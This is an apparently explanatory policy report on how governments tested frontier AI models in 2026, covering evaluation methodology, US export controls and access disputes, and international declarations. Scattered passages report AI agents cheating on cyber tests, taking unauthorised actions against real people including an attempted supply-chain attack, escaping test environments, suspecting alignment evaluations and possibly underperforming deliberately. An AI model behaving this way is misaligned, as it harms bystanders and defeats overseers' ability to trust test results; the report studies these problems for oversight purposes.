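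The Network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise by early December 2026, but two of its members ran a smaller one. Werner (2026) reports in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* that the Korean and Singaporean institutes gave agents routine office tasks to see whether they would leak sensitive data. The institutes found that the agents sometimes did, even when nobody was trying to trick them.

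### Why the same test can give different results

Two institutes can competently run the same test on the same model and report quite different numbers. The joint tests include several examples of how this happens.

One is the way they count attempts. The American institute let o1 try each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times. If every attempt counts equally, o1 solved 34.5%. If one success in ten is enough, it solved 45%. Evaluators call these scores pass@1 and pass@10. The gap can be much wider than this. For a model that has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

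1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts (pass@1), its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (pass@10) is about 65%. Pass@1 is the better measure of how reliable a model is. Pass@10 is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, because that attacker needs only one success.

Chance can also affect scores, because many tests are small. AISI scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36% on apprentice-level cyber tasks in November 2024 and at 46% in the o1 report a month later. It tested a pre-release version the first time and the public version the second, but the o1 report included only 13 tasks at that level, so a single task changes the score by almost eight points. Reports can also contain errors. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's score on these tasks as 46% in the summary and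 36% in the results.

The same setting can affect one model much more than another. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the cyber part of the third exercise, one model did worse at higher temperatures while the other hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited how unusual its choices could be. (The full report and AISI's summary disagree about which model was which.) If two institutes had chosen temperatures independently, they could have disagreed about which model was better.

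The amount of computing used also affects test results, and more so for newer models. In the third exercise, doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. By 2026, AISI was finding that higher limits changed the measured ability of agents and even how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. An institute with a small budget could therefore report that a model is weaker than it is.

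Faults unrelated to the model can also affect test results. In the third exercise, agents ran into bugs in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed version to save money, and the Network's guide warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts.

Shared software removes some of these differences, since two institutes that use Inspect can exchange the code and settings of a test, but they still have to work out which settings are right. One suggestion from the third exercise is to try several settings on a few tasks before the full test and choose the best ones for each model. This gives a better estimate of what each model can do but makes the comparison less uniform.

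### What a test can establish

Testing gives much better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. By completing the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 showed that it could attack a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it a way in. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too little computing power or a broken tool. Testers also have a limited time before release, set by the developer, while users have months afterward to find a better method.

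In both of their 2024 reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model is safe or suitable for release. Partner governments should read later tests the same way. A good result from AISI means that its testers did not find certain abilities or faults in one version of the model in the time they had.

A successful test result can also mislead, because the agent may have cheated. It may search for the answer online or find a solution file left in the test environment, and an automatic grader will give it full marks. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber tests. The main way to catch cheating is to read the record of what the agent did, and AISI and CAISI have published a joint paper on how to do this.

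Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), and has since tightened its security. Any institute that uses AISI's tasks should also want to learn from this incident.

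The hardest problem is that a model may realise it is being tested. The third exercise showed early signs of this. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then called this an "exercise" and advised using such simulations responsibly. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

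An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave. Testers might, for example, give it a chance to switch off its own monitoring and see whether it does. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. The 96% figure means that AISI had very few cases in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, which are the most informative ones. It does not prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions, and the model may have considered the possibility of a test without believing it.

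Tests of ability suffer less from this, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model could still deliberately do badly, though. Testers can try to make the setting more realistic, but that is difficult. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

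The Network's guide asks evaluators to report any suspicion a model expresses that it is being tested, and warns that a model may be suspicious without saying so. An institute that receives only a score from a partner cannot tell whether the model suspected a test. It needs the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning where the developer provides it. For an unreleased model, these are among the things a developer is most likely to keep confidential.

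## Why alliances matter for access to models

Britain's AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. In 2026 the US government twice hindered this testing, through export controls in June and a private request to developers in September. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, so other partner governments have reason to ask what their own access would depend on.

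One answer is that it depends on alliances. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies in a few countries build nearly all frontier models.
2. People in other countries bear part of the risk.
3. A government needs access to a model before release to oversee it well.
4. The home government can block that access.
5. A partner government's oversight therefore depends on its relations with the home government.

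The conclusion also assumes that the partner has no other good way to get access to the models, and that the home government treats its allies better than everyone else. The second assumption was false in June but true in October.

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in July that Britain could not be sure of getting access to advanced AI, or on what terms. Having a developer based in Britain may not help. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American, and AISI gets access to its models under the same kind of voluntary agreement it has with OpenAI.

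The third premise is more debatable. Before release, a developer can repair a weak safeguard without taking a product away from anyone. Anthropic had to repair Fable 5 after launch, when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The repair took less than three weeks, but the government had cut off every user in the meantime.

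*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns against treating early access as better in itself, since tests before launch miss a good deal. But a partner government may also need permission to test after launch, because developers now release some models only to approved organisations. AISI, for example, could not test Mythos 5.1 just by buying a subscription.

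### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the clearest evidence for the fourth premise. The order applied even to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The legal basis was less solid than the effect, and the department did not publish it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These let officials send a single company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, as they had done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

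It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the weights and American export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of the law. Anthropic still complied within hours, so the government blocked access without having to win the legal argument.

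The White House and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

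Anthropic later tested the most serious example in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This makes the worldwide shutdown look out of proportion to this particular flaw.

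Users abroad had no warning that they would lose access to the models. SC Media UK reports that the legal AI company Legion went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days.

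The order also applied to foreign testers. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private organisations, but the directive as Anthropic describes it did not allow British officials to continue. They had access to Mythos 5 again by 25 July at the latest, when AISI began a round of cyber tests described in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

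The office of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, tried to use the alliance to lobby for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated that they would probably lift the controls for every country or for none. They had reportedly meant to force Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, not to target Britain or Europe.

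On 26 June, the Commerce Department relaxed the order with a letter allowing a list of trusted partner organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Every organisation on the list was American, Chatham House notes. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model four days before the controls ended, while the British government had to wait.

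### The September request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, who use the company's strongest cyber models to find and repair flaws. Comparable American organisations received the model before release, but AISI did not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that this was a first for an Anthropic model.

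Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. A likely one emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico described a request, and there is no sign that it had legal force, though some later accounts call it an order or a ban.

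A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the government was asking "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access unless American agencies had always gone first without anyone saying so.

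| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Launched 9 June | Tested the safeguards before launch |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June | Export controls barred all foreign nationals |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | Tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early September | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Launched 1 September | None before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Launched 22 September | Unclear |
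| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested a pre-release version |

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, the only model it is known to have missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models launched on 22 September as well, but does not establish whether AISI had seen them by then.

The two developers may have behaved differently. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and the company had already said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. OpenAI declined to comment. It had shown GPT-6 Astra to AISI only weeks earlier, so either American agencies had finished with that model or the White House had not yet asked OpenAI to wait. Alternatively, officials may have been stricter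 about Mythos 5.1 because its safeguards are looser than those of an ordinary public model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had begun on 1 September, so by then it had lasted 40 days, and the institute had missed the chance to test that model before launch.

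The White House has not explained the change. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. That is plausible, although the story reflects well on Narayan and came out the day before he gave a major speech. The request may also have lapsed, since it asked developers to wait only until the American review was over. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, points to a softer American attitude to international safety work. It also mentions that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most.

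In September, The Next Web suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if AISI saw Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI did see Mythos 5.2 before release, so by that test its access has recovered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for Britain to base a strategy on AISI for more than another two years. Access to one later model does not refute a two-year forecast, particularly when the White House has published no rule that would stop it from making the same request again.

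### How much the alliance helped

Britain's alliance with the United States did not help it get access to models in June, but apparently helped a good deal in October. In June the administration wanted the models off the market, and exempting Britain would have defeated that purpose. In September it was deciding who should see a model and in what order, so it could give Britain earlier access with little downside. An alliance probably helps most when a government is choosing who gets access first, rather than trying to withdraw a model altogether.

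Being a US ally is not enough to secure early access to models. Narayan told Reuters in August that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model, and that no other country except the United States did. Canada and Australia also share intelligence with Washington through the Five Eyes, but they have no comparable access.

Britain stands apart because of its institute, AISI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers AISI more capable overall than CAISI and called AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent". American developers get useful findings from AISI, and CAISI uses its software, so the United States also loses something when AISI cannot test models. A country that wants similar access would probably need both good relations with Washington and testers whom the developers find useful.

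### Washington's case for going first

A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed the flaws in their own software. If American agencies see it first, they can fix government networks before anyone else learns what the model can find. Each additional organisation with early access also increases the risk that secrets could leak. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) places the request amid wider White House concern about the cyber risks of new models.

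AISI's record gives some reason for caution. Agents acted against real people during its July cyber tests, and investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. But American companies had similar accidents that summer, so this is an argument for better containment everywhere, not just in Britain.

The risk of leaks is a weaker reason for delay than it seems. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the most attractive target is the company that holds the weights. Testers who use a model through the company's servers add less risk.

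The argument from American security justifies a short head start but not an open-ended one, because Britain runs much of the same software. While American agencies alone have the model, they may learn of holes in British networks that the British do not know about. Allies also have reason to be uneasy because Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. A fixed limit on any delay for partners would help, similar to the 30-day cap that the June executive order already places on the government's early access. Alternatively, officials could let AISI test at the same time as CAISI, as it did in 2024.

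### Access without Washington's goodwill

The European Union is the best counterexample to the argument that access to models depends on alliances. No large developer wants to lose the European market, and the AI Office can use its powers there without asking Washington. RUSI stresses that these powers rest on a published law, whereas the American order sets its threshold in a classified document that outsiders cannot check.

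Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly questioned both companies about containment and testing by mid-October. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the investigations may also determine how far the Commission's power extends inside AI labs.

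An investigation of this kind lets Europe influence how a developer behaves, but it begins after something has gone wrong. The EU has done worse on early access than Britain, which has no such law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's launch, and it did not get Mythos 5.1. Legal powers may even slow access, since, according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open a model to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

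EU law also has a gap where Europe most needs access. If Washington restricts a model to American organisations, the developer has probably not offered it in the EU, so the AI Office may have no legal right to examine it. If a model is on sale in Europe, the Commission could force its developer to disobey either the EU or the US government. That would give the company a strong reason to lobby Washington, which gives Europe leverage, though it would work slowly.

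Governments without access to closed models can also test open-weight ones, some of which have come close to the best closed models on cyber tests. But closed models are still the most capable at exploiting flaws for now, as RUSI acknowledges, and governments can learn little about an unreleased American model's safeguards by testing a Chinese open model. Testing also usually starts after the weights are public, when it is too late for a government to ask the developer to withhold them.

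Open models are more useful as a substitute for American products when access fails, but even this use may depend on Washington. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if the United States asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and their fallback.

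A partner could also rely on contracts with developers. AISI already has voluntary agreements, but in September a White House request was apparently enough to override one. A firmer contract might have given Anthropic grounds to refuse, because the request was not an order. Microsoft has similarly promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. In June, however, Anthropic faced a legal directive, and a contract with a foreign institute does not exempt an American company from US law.

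Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey therefore recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The promise would then at least come from the party most able to block access. At the G7 summit in June, governments tried to revive the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models. Chatham House worries that such a scheme would widen the gap between countries with access and those without. It would, because Chile and Nigeria, for example, would have little prospect of joining.

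Britain could instead require developers to submit their models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Narayan told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. A British law would give AISI more power over reluctant companies, but if the White House were reluctant, the law would face the same difficulty as the EU's, and Britain's smaller market would give it less leverage.

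### What reliance on an ally costs

The most obvious drawback of access that depends on a favour is that unrelated disputes can spread to AI. In April, The National (2026) reported that Trump seemed to have frozen talks on a technology deal with Britain and was unhappy about its digital services tax and food safety rules. After AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software sooner if it regulated online speech less. Byrne was not speaking for the government, and no official has publicly linked AISI's access to trade or speech. But a partner in this position has to consider whether each disagreement with Washington could affect its access.

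The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned that Trump could shut down much of the British government's computing in a dispute over Greenland, Israel or trade. Computer Weekly reported this warning alongside the case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions in 2025. Losing an arrangement to test models would do far less immediate damage than losing email and cloud services, but both depend on access that the United States could cut off.

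A government in this position may also keep quiet to protect its access. There is a little evidence of this in Britain. When AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and said that the institute still worked closely with the company. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that officials were more worried in private (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

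Ministers have still spoken publicly about policy. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in the summer, told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, a goal that Trump opposes. Narayan was due to warn in a speech on 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, that frontier laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. Any pressure to stay quiet seems to affect what Britain says about particular companies and decisions more than what it says about regulation. It could also affect which findings AISI publishes, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

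Restricting access also hurts the United States, which gives allies some protection. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source says foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Europe paid for Galileo and China built BeiDou because they feared the United States might deny them its GPS signal.

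Some countries are already hedging against losing access to foreign models. A group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed new measures to build up Europe's own AI infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski think that competing directly with the United States and China is nearly impossible for a country of Britain's size. They would prefer it to run existing frontier models on its own computers. That would protect British users from a sudden cut-off, but it would not give AISI early access to the next model.

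The remaining drawback is that an alliance leaves rivals out. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. The declaration is about protecting an industry, and its reported terms include nothing on testing models for dangerous abilities. Washington could later reward such cooperation with access to models, which would tie oversight more closely to the contest with China.

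News of the declaration came four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss guardrails, and a day before the new American chip controls. At the White House in September, Xi had already objected to the two countries guarding against each other. The United States and its partners can answer that China restricts its own technology too. But his complaint still points to a practical problem for oversight, because China is the other government with frontier developers at home. An alliance with Washington doesn't give a partner early access to Chinese models, and AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had launched it.

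Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could become an honest broker in technical work such as verification, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Chinese officials would have to trust it, and they may be slow to do so while it needs Washington's consent to access the models it mainly exists to test.

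## Joint declarations by groups of governments

Most governments have neither testers like Britain's nor a close alliance with Washington, so a joint declaration is often their only formal say on frontier AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a July 2026 UN dialogue on AI governance had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). A government can sign a declaration without ratifying anything, spending money or admitting inspectors. This makes it possible for dozens to agree on the same text, but critics doubt that signing it changes much.

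### What a declaration can do

A declaration can give many governments the same vocabulary. If Britain and Canada agree between themselves on what counts as a serious AI incident, Kenya and Japan have no particular reason to adopt their definition. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 agreed on a definition of frontier models, and the Center for American Progress used part of it word for word in its 2026 analysis of American policy.

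Governments can also put on record that a danger exists. The Bletchley signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and an official who later dismisses the danger has to explain why their government signed. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017, though more capable models probably explain most of that increase.

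Finally, a group of governments can set up a body that serves all of them, such as a scientific panel. A body set up by two governments normally serves only those two.

A joint declaration is more useful if its promises are specific, the governments with authority over developers sign it, and someone checks whether the signatories keep their promises. A promise is specific if an outsider could tell a year later whether a signatory had kept it. Authority over developers belongs mainly to the United States and China, and to the EU within its own market. Checking can be as simple as requiring a report before the next meeting.

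### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have issued declarations at four AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | Who signed | Main commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Identify the risks together and develop policies on them | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Cooperate on safety science; propose risk thresholds | The Network, but no agreed thresholds |
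| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Make AI inclusive, safe and sustainable | Projects on public-interest AI and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and UK | Spread AI's benefits more widely | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools |

The governments that mattered most signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they promised little that anyone could measure. They agreed to identify risks and develop policies, and accepted that national approaches might differ. None promised to test a model or block its release. A smaller group, which did not include China, agreed on a separate statement about testing models before and after release.

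The most useful result of the Bletchley summit was the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the countries that attended nominated advisers. He delivered an interim version in time for the Seoul summit six months later and a full one before the Paris summit. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it does not examine whether they have kept their promises.

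In Seoul, ministers said they would identify the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The statement leaders issued in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds.

Each host of the AI summits chose its own agenda. Britain held a safety summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and the series has no permanent secretariat to track unfinished work. The French government wanted to discuss investment, jobs and energy as well as safety, so it had little reason to press other governments on a promise they had made in Seoul.

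The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. China signed, but the statement required nothing specific of Chinese developers, so China's signature added little to oversight.

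The New Delhi declaration brought the United States, China and Britain back together. It was voluntary and dealt mainly with skills, access to computing, energy and economic growth. Its main contribution to safety was a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Developers separately promised to improve testing in more languages. That has some value because models can be less safe in languages their developers tested less, according to a UN scientific panel cited by allAfrica. But the governments could all sign partly because the declaration didn't require any of them to change how they treated frontier models.

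A smaller group can sometimes assign work and keep the United States involved. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that in June 2026 the leaders of seven large democracies, including Trump, said they would assign finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Those officials can be asked for their findings, but the assignment concerns the economy and gives no government access to a model.

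### The companies' commitments at Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies, among them Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set out what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how the company would keep the risk from its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

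Publication is easy to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the American evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. They included the leading American developers but none of the three Chinese signatories. Companies closest to the frontier were therefore more likely to have published than the rest.

It is much harder to tell whether a company would stop. Each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The change is commercially understandable, but the Seoul commitment contains no exception for competition.

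The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise, and the company replied that it was keeping its commitments. Both positions are arguable because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing information about an individual model.

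The Seoul commitments also do little to help a partner government get access to models. They refer to evaluations by a company's home government and by other bodies that government considers appropriate. So when the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers, the developers could agree without breaking those commitments.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

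The Call for Control began with warnings from inside the AI industry. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He was already discussing AI with foreign colleagues. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call at the United Nations in New York on 21 September.

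The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which is about a page long. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The office of one signatory, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, had learned of one such case, OpenAI's Medicare breach, only about two days earlier.

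Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland provided two signatures, from its president and its prime minister. The others came from:

- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the European Commission
- Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific: Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
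- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- North America: Canada

Foreign ministers signed the Call for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It remains open to other leaders, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) already counted 21 countries a day later.

The leaders address their demands to companies, governments and the members of the United Nations.

| Who should act | What the leaders call for | What they leave open |
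|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment | Who makes the tests mandatory, and what happens if a model fails |
| Companies | Independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Who counts as qualified, how long they get, and whether they see a version without safeguards |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Which incidents are serious, and who receives the reports |
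| Governments and regional organisations | Scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for countries in every region | Who pays |
| UN member states | Explore an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Its powers, its members and the thresholds |

The Call is much more specific than the statements from Paris and New Delhi. An outsider can check whether a developer has its models tested before release.

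"Mandatory" could mean required by law or by a company's own rules. News agency AFP described the demands as "binding safety measures" in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The leaders ask companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols, but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. A company could make tests compulsory for its staff and drop the rule days later. Legislation would prevent that, and any signatory could pass it for its own market without waiting for the others.

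The demand for an international institution is the most weakly worded, since UN members need only "explore" one, with no deadline. The mention of thresholds revives the task ministers set themselves in Seoul more than two years earlier.

The Call has little authority over developers. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. That day, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). None of the signatories is home to one of the leading developers, so most of them could not order what they were asking for.

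The European Commission's signature means more than most of the others because the Commission has powers under the AI Act, and outsiders can compare how its AI Office uses them with what it signed in the Call.

The signatories also did not appoint anyone to check on progress, set a date for another meeting, or promise to report on what they had done. Norway's government was nonetheless working on a new AI safety strategy by 12 October, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

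### The ministers' meeting of 18 September

Three days before the launch, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of what the UK Cabinet Office calls "like-minded ministers" to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. The participants do not appear to have published a joint text or an attendance list, so outsiders cannot judge their commitments.

Solomon seems to have wanted a permanent organisation. On 22 September he said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international body for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7 was a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, Britain, France and Japan, none of which had signed the Call. But the talks were private, so the other governments have made no public promise that they would have to explain abandoning if they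 lost interest.

### What followed the Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI executives at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Its signatories cite the Call for Control as part of the groundwork. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

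The Paris Call fills some gaps in the Call for Control. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different institutes' tests.

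The wording on access for testers, however, became softer once companies were signing too. The Call for Control asks for mandatory testing, but developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Elsewhere, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That may matter in the EU, but it adds little in the United States, where developers volunteer for federal testing.

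US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion in Paris, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. That would penalize companies that reject them, but France would need EU legislation to apply this condition across the single market.

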